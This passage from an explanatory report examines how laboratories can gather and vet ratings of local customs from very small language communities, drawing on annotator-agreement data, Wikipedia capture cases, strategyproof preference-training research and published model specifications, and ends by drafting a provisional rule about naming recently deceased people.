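The usual online platforms had no suitable workers, so the researchers trained native speakers and appointed a leader for each language to control quality. The annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the final label was the one most of them chose.

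| Language | Annotators | Annotators per tweet | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 7 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Swahili | 5 | 3 | 0.55 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 3 | 3 | 0.61 |
| isiXhosa | 3 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Amharic | 11 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Oromo | 9 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 3 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Algerian Arabic | 7 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Yorùbá | 4 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Hausa | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Twi | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
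| Igbo | 6 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 3 | 0.81 |
| isiZulu | 3 | 3 | 0.81 |

Seven of the languages had only three annotators, including Hausa, which has about 77 million speakers. Those seven averaged 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the five languages with seven or more annotators. In the same seven languages, speakers had first picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive, and Muhammad and colleagues think this selection explains some of the highest scores, so the gap doesn't mean that small teams are better.

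The agreement column uses Randolph's free-marginal kappa, which treats chance differently from alpha. With three labels, chance agreement is set at one third, however common each label is. Twi's score of 0.75 therefore means that pairs of annotators agreed on about 83% of tweets. But 84% of the Twi tweets ended up with the label "abusive". If the annotators' individual labels were equally lopsided, chance alone would produce 72% agreement, and alpha would be only about 0.40. The same calculation lowers Kinyarwanda's score only from 0.81 to 0.80, because its labels are more evenly spread. Twi and Hausa have the same score, but for Twi it is weak evidence that the annotators could tell the three kinds of tweet apart.

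The researchers did release every individual label, so others can look for regional patterns instead of relying on the majority.

### Settling what counts as correct

To count errors in a text, people have to agree on what it should have said, and for many small languages nobody has settled this. Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues explain the difficulty in *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*, using the example of Rohingya, which has 1.8 to 2.8 million speakers. They work for CLEAR Global, which works with community linguists in crises. They write about voice technology, but anyone who checks labels faces the same questions.

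Checking a label requires knowing which variety and script the text is supposed to be in, and who decides the variety. People have written Rohingya in the Latin, Arabic, Urdu and Burmese scripts, and Endangered Alphabets' *hanifi rohingya* describes a fifth, Hanifi, which a Rohingya committee completed in the 1980s. A fluent speaker who reads only Latin letters can't judge an answer in Hanifi, and if the speaker marks it as unreadable, staff may conclude that the model writes bad Rohingya.

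Even in a single script, two people may spell the same word differently and both be right. An automatic comparison would count one spelling as an error. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which covers speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, reports that some native speakers are uncomfortable writing their language, so other people sometimes wrote the transcripts. A mismatch may therefore come from the writer rather than the speaker.

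Kemp and colleagues leave open who should decide which errors matter most, though they insist that the community must take part. Other projects have at least written down their standards. Under the guide for *SEATauBench* (2026), a test in Southeast Asian languages, native speakers should not mark a translation as wrong just because they prefer different wording. *XHotpotQA* (2026) sorts errors by consequence, from cosmetic ones to those that make the label invalid, and allows only cosmetic errors in its corrected version.

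In the four-rater community, the staff could dictate the same ten sentences to each rater over the phone and compare what the raters write. Where the spellings differ but the raters accept each other's versions, the staff should treat all of them as correct. They should also let raters answer "right in another district, wrong in mine". Without that option, a rater who knows both customs has to report one of them as a mistake.

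### Checks for one to four raters

The staff can check even a lone rater against that rater's earlier answers. About a month after the first session, they mix ten old items into a new batch. Suppose all four raters relabel their ten items and change eight of the 40 labels. If every label has the same chance $e$ of being a slip, a repeated label changes with probability $2e(1-e)$, so $e$ is about 11%. With only 40 repeats, anything from roughly 5% to 24% is plausible. Re-rating detects tiredness, inattention and unclear items, but it misses lasting errors, such as a custom the rater misremembers both times. Raters change some labels because they have reconsidered, so the staff should ask about changes before counting them as slips.

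Written reasons can reveal persistent misunderstandings. If a rater accepts a notice because "every word is spelled correctly", the staff can easily see that there is a problem with the translated instructions. Reasons can also reveal that agreement means little, as when two raters reject the same notice on different grounds. They are less useful for catching sincere false beliefs, which people can explain as fluently as true ones. The staff also need the reasons in a language they can read, and a rater who translates another's reasons can introduce errors.

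*Planted items* are ones whose answers the staff already know. Staff can make some without reading the language, for example by presenting a wedding announcement as a funeral notice or inserting text from a neighboring language. A rater who guesses yes or no at random has a 3% chance of getting all five right. The five planted items and ten repeats would take each rater 15 to 30 minutes at the labelling speed assumed earlier. Planted items test attention, so a rater can pass them all and know nothing about mourning. The staff shouldn't plant items about the custom itself, because the only "known" answer would be their own guess, and raters who wanted to keep the work would learn to give it.

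When two or more raters discuss their independent ratings, they can separate slips from real differences. One may realize they misread the date, or explain that people across the river do it another way. The staff should keep the first ratings, in case anyone later changes an answer to defer to an elder. Discussion also tends to cover only the disagreements. In the Indian audit, the third reader settled the cases where the first two differed, so any mistake they shared went uncorrected. A panel of three can reduce this risk if the third person also rates a few of the items on which the others agreed, without seeing their answers.

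*Back-translation* means translating a text back into the staff's language without seeing the original. It is good at catching missing sentences, wrong numbers and a lost "not", but it can hide word-for-word translation errors. If a sentence about American politics contains the Hausa for "planned parents", software might well restore "Planned Parenthood" and make the bad translation look perfect. Back-translation also often removes rudeness and odd spelling. For a language with 40,000 speakers, there may be no usable software, and a human translator from the panel would lose hours of time for other work. Even a perfect back-translation shows only what the text said, not whether a rater was right to accept it.

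The last option is to pay an outside reader who knows a related language. Such a person has no family ties to the panel and can notice text in the wrong language, copied passages and nonsense. When Kreutzer and colleagues tested readers without proficiency on one collection of translations, the readers matched proficient speakers on 79% of lines when deciding only whether a line was correct, and on 66% when choosing among six categories. Some used dictionaries and web searches, and 100 lines could take two hours.

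A reader who speaks a similar language can also misunderstand the text. Michigan Public's *Finding The Right Words To Help Rohingya Refugees* (2018) gives the hypothetical example of an aid worker in Bangladesh who speaks Chittagonian, which resembles Rohingya. A refugee tells her *gaa-lamani biaram*, literally "my body is falling apart", and she may not realize that it means diarrhea. The outside reader needs a way to answer "not sure", and somebody from the community should settle those items. If the reader checks 20 random items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, even if the reader would have recognized any error in them.

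## Preventing capture by unrepresentative raters

A set of labels can pass all of these checks and still come from people who don't represent the community. *Capture* occurs when a few such people control the community's stated norms, whether or not they intend to.

Capture probably happens most often by accident. The people a laboratory can reach are more likely than other members of the community to be urban, educated, male or living abroad, and their habits can become the rule for everyone. An outsider, such as a retired missionary or a keen language learner, can have the same effect by volunteering where few members do. Capture can also be deliberate. A religious faction, a political party or a family in a dispute might put its own people forward as raters, and staff who can't read the language would take them for ordinary volunteers.

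### How much the choice of raters matters

Where raters are plentiful, researchers can compare one group's labels with another's. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) did this with MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts. The experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so Jha focused on 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Even there, the experts and the crowd gave different verdicts on 23.6% of comparisons, counting a tie as a verdict, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Results were similar on MT-Bench, another public test, where the test's creators and recruited experts differed on 30.5% of 246 items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

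On both tests, the six models nevertheless ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used, but this doesn't show that the choice of group is unimportant. On MultiPref, four of the five gaps between neighboring models were small enough for a switch of groups to reverse them, and Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one model would change places. With ten models, the chance would be 86%. A ranking also averages over thousands of labels, whereas preference training uses each label separately. A laboratory that trained on those 2,885 comparisons would teach its model to prefer opposite responses on about one in 11 of them, depending on which group it hired.

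Some of that difference is ordinary disagreement, since two pairs of experts would also contradict each other sometimes. Jha doesn't report how often. Three model judges provide better evidence that the groups really differ. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the two groups were interchangeable, a judge should agree with both about equally.

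In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers that a model without safety filtering gave to gender-related prompts. Participants scored each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale.

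The differences carried over into the models. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or white participants' ratings scored about five points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings, respectively. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so these results partly reflect how that model rates emotional awareness. The racial difference is also odd, since Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers than white participants had.

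The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's label. Averaging the ratings achieved 0.229, even though it leaves only one label per answer, as a majority vote does, and so gives the model fewer examples than keeping every rating. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed achieved just 0.039, probably in part because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little to train on. A laboratory that keeps only unanimous labels to guard against odd raters may therefore discard most of its data.

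Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced sample and recruited from a large online platform, but they still ended up with too few conservatives, older adults and members of gender minorities. A laboratory with four raters is much less likely to avoid accidental skew.

### Scots and Greenlandic Wikipedia

There are few records of what happens to a rater panel over ten years, but the smaller editions of Wikipedia are a similar case. Wikipedia has about 300 language editions, whose editors set most of their own rules, and in many editions a handful of volunteers write on behalf of everyone who speaks the language.

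Scots, a close relative of English, has more than a million speakers. In August 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written nearly 23,000 articles on the Scots Wikipedia, about a third of the total. One reporter described the articles as English in a put-on Scottish accent, with no regard for Scots grammar or vocabulary. The teenager apologized and seems to have meant well. Volunteers deleted most of the teenager's articles, and the edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021.

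The problem was easy to see. If a third of the articles came from someone who didn't know the language, a Scots speaker who opened ten at random had a 98% chance of finding at least one of them. As early as 2014, a journalist had noted that the site read like a transcript of English in a Scottish accent, and that one editor had proposed closing it because they thought it was a joke. But nobody had the job of finding Scots speakers and asking them to read a sample. The article count also made the project look healthy, even though one person had written a large share of it. In the same way, a large set of labels can make a panel seem to have enough raters when one person produced many of the labels.

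Greenlandic, with roughly 60,000 speakers, is closer in size to the running example. In September 2025, the committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition. One of its members explained why in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and translation software and AI tools had frequently produced nonsense. The one active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to keep finding and deleting the nonsense.

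Outsiders and their software filled the gap that speakers had left in the Greenlandic Wikipedia, without any faction taking it over. The committee thought the result could misrepresent the language. Developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so a model may also have learned some of its Greenlandic from such pages. The committee noted an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland, so more recruiting might not have saved it. A laboratory with one expert and more and more machine-written labels should consider withdrawing the local rules until more people want to take part.

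### Ten years of Croatian Wikipedia

A small group of administrators took control of the Croatian edition of Wikipedia's rules, even though the edition had plenty of speakers and readers. From at least 2011 to 2020, these administrators, volunteers who can block other users, introduced far-right bias and disinformation. For example, between 2017 and 2020, the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War, described it as a "collection and labor camp". The administrators blocked people who objected and, according to Community Data Science Collective's *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, ran fake accounts to make their policies look popular.

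Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, compared Croatian Wikipedia with the Serbian edition, which uses the same software and a closely related language and also attracted nationalists. In 2022 they interviewed five Croatian editors, four Serbian editors, and six people with experience of other editions or of Wikipedia as a whole. They coded the transcripts line by line, grouped the codes into themes, and concluded that three conditions together had favored capture.

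The Croatian and Serbian editions were worth capturing because they had many readers, and stories about the nation mattered to those readers. The same was not true of the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, and nobody took them over, even though each had only about 40 active editors and should have been easier to overwhelm. Being small was therefore not enough to make an edition a target.

The Croatian edition was also closed to newcomers. A founder of the Serbian edition recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and letting anyone who stayed for two months appoint other administrators. In the Croatian edition, practically only one active user had that power for a time, and people rose through personal connections. An interviewee described how another leading administrator had friends appointed, including two with access to the data used to expose fake accounts. One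 of the two later fabricated such data. Editors of the Serbian edition recalled an even mix of liberals and right-wingers, so somebody was usually willing to object.

Finally, the Croatian edition had few written limits on its administrators, with no procedure for removing them and no policy on when they could block someone. The Serbian edition had both. It also let people vote on administrators only if their accounts were at least three months old and had made some recent edits, which made fake accounts less useful. The edition had the support of Wikimedia Serbia, a registered nonprofit whose public work drew outside attention to the project.

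A comparison of two editions based on 15 people's memories can't establish which of these conditions mattered most. The Serbian edition also had more active editors, averaging 318 a month since 2016 compared with 181 for the Croatian edition, and Kharazian and colleagues accept that having more editors helps a community resist capture. The Community Data Science Collective calls the Croatian case an outlier, although editors have reported similar problems in the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

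The slow response is easier to document. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, recounts that editors had been complaining since about 2007. News stories date back to 2010, but the main administrators lost their positions only around 2020. A public complaints procedure existed throughout but did not resolve the problem.

### How far a rater panel resembles an encyclopedia

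Kharazian and colleagues believe that their explanation applies to nearly all young wikis and to self-governing online communities in general. But a rater panel doesn't govern itself, because raters can't block one another and the laboratory can dismiss any of them. Fake accounts are harder to run when the laboratory pays people and speaks to them on the phone, although one person could still answer under several relatives' names.

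A rater panel is more exposed than Wikipedia in other ways. Wikipedia publicly records every edit, so anyone who dislikes a sentence can see who wrote it and try to change it. A laboratory keeps its labels private, so someone who gets a strange answer from the model can't tell that a rater's choice caused it. Editors in neighboring countries could also read Croatian, whereas few outsiders may be able to read the language of 40,000 people.

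A laboratory can assess how much a group would gain from capturing a panel much as it would for Wikipedia, as long as it does so separately for each rule. A national party may not care how a chatbot writes funeral notices. But if two lineages dispute who may tell a ceremonial story, either would gain from having the model repeat its version.

A closed group could also gain control of the rating process. A laboratory whose staff can't read the language will naturally rely on the first helpful person who can. If that person finds the other raters, translates the instructions and explains the disagreements, they have much the same power as the only administrator who could appoint others on Croatian Wikipedia. They may use it honestly for years, but the staff would have no way of telling if they stopped.

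### What one or two people can change

In a panel of four, each rater supplies 25% of the answers. Three of the four said no to writing a dead person's name. Replacing one of them with someone who would write it would lower the share of objectors from 75% to 50%, while replacing the fourth rater with an objector would instead raise it to 100%.

The effect on a rule question is larger. With raters who are right 85% of the time, three noes and one yes gave a 97% probability that custom forbids the name. If one of those noes is replaced by a dishonest yes, the answers split two against two and the probability drops to 50%. If the staff discover the lie and discard that answer, the remaining two noes and one yes raise the probability only to 85%.

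On a panel of four, two raters who always vote together can block any majority, because the other two can at best tie with them. If a third rater joins them, they control every vote. The table shows how this changes with the size of the panel. The last column assumes that the laboratory picks raters at random from a pool in which 10% of people belong to an organized faction.

| Raters | One person's share | People needed to block a majority | Chance that a 10% faction can block |
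|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 25% | 2 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 20% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 11% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 16 | 6% | 8 | 0.006% |

A panel of four is more vulnerable than a panel of three, because two people can block either one and a fourth seat adds another chance of including a faction member. A fifth rater would cut the risk from 5.2% to 0.9%. Sixteen raters, which the laboratory might reach by translating its instructions, would nearly eliminate it.

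These chances assume that a faction waits for the laboratory to pick its members, which a faction that wants control won't do. If one of its members joins and then recommends a friend, the faction can block a panel of four immediately. A panel can also be skewed by accident, since four people from the same town may answer every question alike without having spoken to one another.

### Medians and majority votes

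A common defense against extreme ratings is to use the median, the middle score, instead of the mean. With four scores, the median is the average of the middle two. Suppose four raters score a funeral notice from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fine), and three of them give it a 2. The median will be 2 whatever score the fourth rater gives, while a 5 would raise the mean to 2.75.

A panel whose members agree closely hardly needs protection from one unrepresentative rater. But when a question divides a small panel, the median can give one rater twice as much influence as the mean does. If the other three scores are 1, 1 and 5, a fourth rater who changes their score from 1 to 5 moves the median from 1 to 3, but the mean only from 2 to 3.

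With an even number of raters, medians don't fully remove the incentive to exaggerate, because raising the higher of the two middle scores can raise the median. Suppose the others give 1, 3 and 5, and a rater thinks the notice deserves a 4. An honest answer gives a median of 3.5, but reporting a 5 gives the 4 the rater wanted. The laboratory could always take the lower of the two middle scores, which would remove this incentive but make its results stricter.

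On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote gives raters no reason to lie, since answering "yes" when they want "no" can only make "no" less likely. But honest answers don't prevent capture if the raters are unrepresentative. If three members of one faction form a majority, they can all answer honestly and win every vote.

### Training that resists strategic answers

Researchers have begun to study raters who answer strategically to influence a model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that common training methods in effect combine preferences by Borda count, a voting method in which an answer earns a point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. A rater who knows this may have a reason to misreport. Someone who wants the model to write the dead person's name could rank the best draft without the name below a clumsy one, so that the better draft earns fewer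 points.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can get a model they like better by answering dishonestly, whatever the other raters do. They show that two recent methods designed for people with differing preferences are not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

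Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ raters, any completely strategyproof method, meaning one that no rater can manipulate, can end up delivering at most $1/k$ of the average satisfaction that the best model would provide, or a quarter with four raters. The proof relies on a classic result that when there are more than two possible outcomes, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two outcomes. With four raters, following one voter may satisfy only that person, and it is possible that nobody likes either of the two fixed outcomes.

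They then propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the answers, with a cautious allowance for errors in the estimates. Under some further assumptions, a rater can gain only a little by lying, and the possible gain halves each time the number of comparisons per rater quadruples. But when raters disagree, part of the guaranteed limit on how far the model can fall short of the best one shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of raters. To halve that part, the laboratory would have to go from four raters to 16, and asking the same four for more comparisons would not help.

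These mathematical results apply to a simplified setting in which a rater's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and they assume that the raters represent the population. The method is designed to stop representative raters from lying, so it does not protect against honest raters who are unrepresentative.

Another approach gives more weight to raters who turn out to be right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, proved that a system of this kind can make honesty each rater's best strategy without paying them for it. Its total shortfall compared with always trusting the most accurate rater grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds only double it. They also showed that the shortfall can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds if the system uses a median,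 because a median doesn't give more weight to raters who have been accurate.

The system suits questions whose answers can be checked later, such as whether a road is congested, which sensors under the pavement can reveal. No similar check exists for whether a funeral notice is respectful. Weighting raters instead by how much they agree with one another, as cultural consensus theory does, would favor the majority.

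Some payment schemes don't require a known correct answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older methods that reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's, which can make it worthwhile to answer honestly. But many of these schemes also pay people who agree beforehand to give the same answer, which is easy to arrange in a small community. For a panel of four, none of this research removes the need to know who the raters are and how they joined.

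### Defenses that suit a small panel

Recruiting raters through separate networks is probably the most useful defense, because it protects against both accidental skew and takeover. To take over the rater pool, a faction that controls a church's recommendations would also have to control the clinic's and the radio station's. The laboratory can easily record who recommended whom. If all three raters who said no came through the same priest, the staff should look for a rater who came through someone else before relying on their answers.

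Capping one person's share of the labels takes even less effort. In the 40-hour plan, each of the four raters corrects nine answers. If one rater corrected another 30, they would supply 39 of the 66 corrections, or 59%. The laboratory can weight those 39 so that together they count as much as another rater's nine, or use the extra 30 only for testing. A cap like this would have limited the teenager's influence on Scots Wikipedia. It doesn't limit two raters who act together, because they still have half the panel's weight.

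Rotating raters is harder, because the four in the running example are the only people who agreed out of the 200 the laboratory could reach. The laboratory cannot replace them without dropping some of its requirements. Replacing a rater also means losing what the staff had learned about that person's reliability. The laboratory can more easily rotate the roles that give raters power. For example, one rater might explain disagreements to the staff this month and another the next. No one who recommends new raters should also decide which raters stay.

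Publishing a rule with its reasons gives other members something specific to dispute. Kharazian and colleagues' interviewees said the Croatian administrators settled their positions in private chats and then presented them as unanimous. A short notice on local radio could say that the model will leave out the names of people who died recently, that three of the four people consulted advised this, and why. It shouldn't identify the four.

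Even when nobody outside the community can judge a custom, an outside reviewer can check how the raters joined, whether anyone lost their place after disagreeing, and whether private answers changed after a group discussion. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, commissioned such a review of the Croatian edition from an outside expert who spoke the language. Smallbones reports that the expert advised the edition to choose its administrators together with its sister editions. The review started only in February 2021, after volunteers had already forced out the leading administrator, so it is good evidence that an outsider can explain a capture but not that one can prevent it.

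Members also need a way to object that doesn't go through the panel, such as a phone line answered in the local language by someone the raters didn't recommend. The laboratory should promise a reply by a fixed date, given how long Croatian editors waited. A faction could flood the line with calls, so staff shouldn't count objections as votes, and should treat the same complaint from ten relatives as one reason to look again. Staff would learn more by calling two unconnected people in the objector's district than from another hundred calls to the line.

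### The costs of vetting

All of these defenses give the laboratory more control over who counts as a good rater, and it can misuse that control without noticing. Suppose the community is evenly divided over a rule and the staff prefer one side. With four random raters, the chance that at least three agree with the staff is 31%. If the staff may replace one rater for "poor quality", and they replace a rater who disagrees with them whenever the panel splits two to two, the chance rises to 50%. Replacing one rater out of four can look reasonable, especially to staff who believe that rater was careless.

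Croatian Wikipedia shows how people in control can use ordinary rules to exclude critics and content they dislike. One interviewee remembered an administrator using a policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. Another interviewee saw contributions on LGBT subjects repeatedly deleted over technicalities of language or style. A laboratory should therefore write down its grounds for removing a rater before it sees any answers, and have someone who doesn't work on the model apply them. It should keep the answers of any rater it removes and report how many it removed.

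Vetting also takes time from the raters it is meant to protect. If background questions, replies to objections and help for new raters took two hours from each of the four raters, that would use eight of the 40 hours, as much as the plan allows for writing test questions. One newer Croatian administrator told Kharazian and colleagues that keeping the site free of vandalism left less time for the rules it still needed. Volunteers who feel under suspicion may also leave, and if two of the four did, neither remaining rater could outvote the other.

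Recording details about raters can also expose them. In a community of 40,000, a rater's district, age and recommender may be enough to identify the person. Kharazian and colleagues described their interviewees only in broad groups for this reason, and the expert who reviewed Croatian Wikipedia remained anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. The laboratory should store these details separately from the ratings, show an outside reviewer only what the review requires, and delete them once it no longer needs them.

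The right amount of vetting depends on who would gain from a rule. A family's standing may be at stake in the ceremonial story, so it is worth checking carefully how each person is connected to the dispute. Hardly anyone would gain from the rule on names, where the most likely problem is that the panel happens to come from the wrong districts. The staff would do better to spend those eight hours finding a fifth rater who lives near the one who said yes.

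## Writing a rule on thin evidence and revising it

If the search for a fifth rater fails, the laboratory will have to write its rule about dead people's names with the evidence it has. Published behavior specifications offer some guidance on local norms, but little on what to do when only four people can describe the norm.

### What laboratories have published

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision added a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That default can't help with a custom the model has barely read about, such as this community's avoidance of names.

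By February 2026, OpenAI had set limits on how far it would adapt a model to a country. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization to change language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI's red lines, which include prohibitions on persecution and mass surveillance, apply everywhere. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI was then piloting a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which is small but has a government and a school curriculum to work from.

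In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Both approaches have trouble with a small community, because whoever writes a rule about a custom, or whichever model uses judgement about it, has to know the custom first. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are shorter and mostly list kinds of harmful output to avoid.

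OpenAI's account of localization doesn't explain how many people the company would need to hear from before adopting a local norm, or what the model should do if the company hears from nobody. Anthropic's constitution largely leaves such cases to Claude. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing specifications, and proposes some.

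### Asking a thousand people

OpenAI has also asked members of the public how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

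Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and gave their reasons. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposed changes to the Spec, which it reviewed internally but did not check with the participants. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that some of the public's input went into the September 2025 version.

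In this exercise, OpenAI looked for shared preferences, so it was very unlikely to find a custom specific to one small community. If it had drawn its 1,000 participants at random from the world, the chance of including anyone from a community of 40,000 would have been about one in 200. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and mentions multiple defaults for different value systems as possible future work.

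### Five ways to handle one norm

A laboratory has roughly five choices for any single norm. OpenAI's documents support three, at least in general terms, and the other two are proposals.

| Choice | What the model does with a dead person's name | Main risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the general default | Writes it | Repeats what three of four raters called a mistake | OpenAI's general rules apply wherever its models run |
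| Ask the user | Asks whether to include it | Bothers people who are grieving | OpenAI's Spec tells the model to seek clarification when it needs to |
| Describe the norm | Writes it and mentions that some people avoid it | Explains a custom to people who grew up with it | Proposal |
| Adopt a provisional rule | Leaves it out and offers to add it | Treats one district's custom as everyone's | Proposal |
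| Leave it to a local organization | Does what the radio station or clinic has chosen | Gives the decision to whoever runs the service | OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within its limits |

The laboratory publishes a *provisional rule* with its evidence, its limits and a condition for review. This format resembles the one that Beltoft and colleagues proposed for Danish models.

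The radio station knows its listeners, which is a reason to let a local organization like it make the choice. But its choice applies only to people who use the model through the station, and everyone else still gets the laboratory's default.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, with its own root rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, and guidelines last. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override a user-level principle, while context alone can override a guideline. A rule about a custom known from four people belongs at the user or guideline level.

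### What each mistake costs

The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a user asks for a funeral notice, and let $p$ be the chance that the people who will hear it want the name left out. The staff scored the harm from wrongly printing the name at 8. Suppose the harm from wrongly leaving it out is 2 if the model offers to add it and 6 if the model refuses, because the family then can't use the notice, and that asking a question does a harm of 1 to every user. The expected harms are then $8p$ for printing the name, $2(1-p)$ for leaving it out with an offer, $6(1-p)$ for leaving it out and refusing, and 1 for asking.

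| Behavior | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 19% | $p$ = 45% | $p$ = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print the name | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Ask first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leave it out, offer to add it | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Leave it out, refuse to add it | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Three of these values of $p$ come from the earlier estimates: 19% is the lower limit from the four answers, 45% is one of the estimates that also used regional data, and 75% is the raters' own share. Printing the name, which the model does now, has the lowest expected loss only if $p$ is below 12.5%. Asking has the lowest expected loss between 12.5% and 50%, and leaving the name out with an offer has the lowest above 50%.

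The laboratory can therefore be very unsure what the community thinks and still be fairly sure that its present default is a poor choice. A rule needs less evidence when people can easily override it. If the model will add the name on request, leaving it out is better than printing it once $p$ passes 20%. If the model won't add it, $p$ must pass 43%.

These conclusions depend on the invented scores, which a rater should check. If wrongly printing the name deserved a 2 instead of an 8, printing would be the best option whenever $p$ was below 50%. The averages also don't show who is harmed. A user can ask for a name that was left out, but a widow who hears it on the radio can do nothing about it.

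Asking and leaving the name out are about equally good in the middle of the range. But the model can't always ask, for example when it prepares a news summary overnight, so the laboratory still needs a rule.

### The rule on names

Suppose the discussion sessions showed that the fourth rater lives across the river and would print the name in a funeral notice, while the other three come from two districts on the near side and would not. The rule might then read as follows.

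| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Status | Provisional, for six months from release |
| Scope | Text in the local language, or for readers in the community, that would name a member who died within the past year |
| Behavior | Leave the name out and refer to the person by family relationship, work or village. Explain in one sentence that many people here avoid the name, and offer to add it. If the user wants the name, write it without a warning. |
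| Exceptions | Write the name at once in legal, medical and government documents, when the user asks who died, or when the name refers to a living person. If the text is for readers across the river, ask first. |
| Evidence | Four raters judged six cases separately. Three, from two districts, would leave the name out of a funeral notice, and each learned the custom from a different relative. The fourth, from across the river, would print it and reports that people there do. All four can read and write two languages. |
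| Confidence | High that the custom exists in two districts. Low on how long it lasts, since the three raters gave periods from six months to two years. Low on the custom across the river, where only one person answered. Unknown how many members want a model to follow the custom. |
| Review | After six months, or sooner if a second person from across the river answers, if two unconnected people object, or if users ask for the name in more than one draft in five |

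For readers across the river, the model asks before printing the name, because one person's report isn't enough to justify printing it there. If the staff started from their 60% guess and the rater is right 85% of the time, there is a 21% chance that custom forbids the name in that district too. With that much risk, asking is better than either alternative.

The confidence entry separates four things because a single word such as "medium" would hide the differences between them. The one-year period is a compromise among three answers and is the weakest part of the rule.

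OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates direct instructions to the model from commentary, and a laboratory could divide this rule the same way. It would give the model the scope, behavior and exceptions, and keep the evidence, confidence and review conditions in commentary for people. The public version may have to omit the districts so that readers can't identify the one rater from across the river.

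It would also be sensible to put this rule in the model's prompt at first instead of training it in, so that staff could change a word in an afternoon.

### When a local norm conflicts with a general rule

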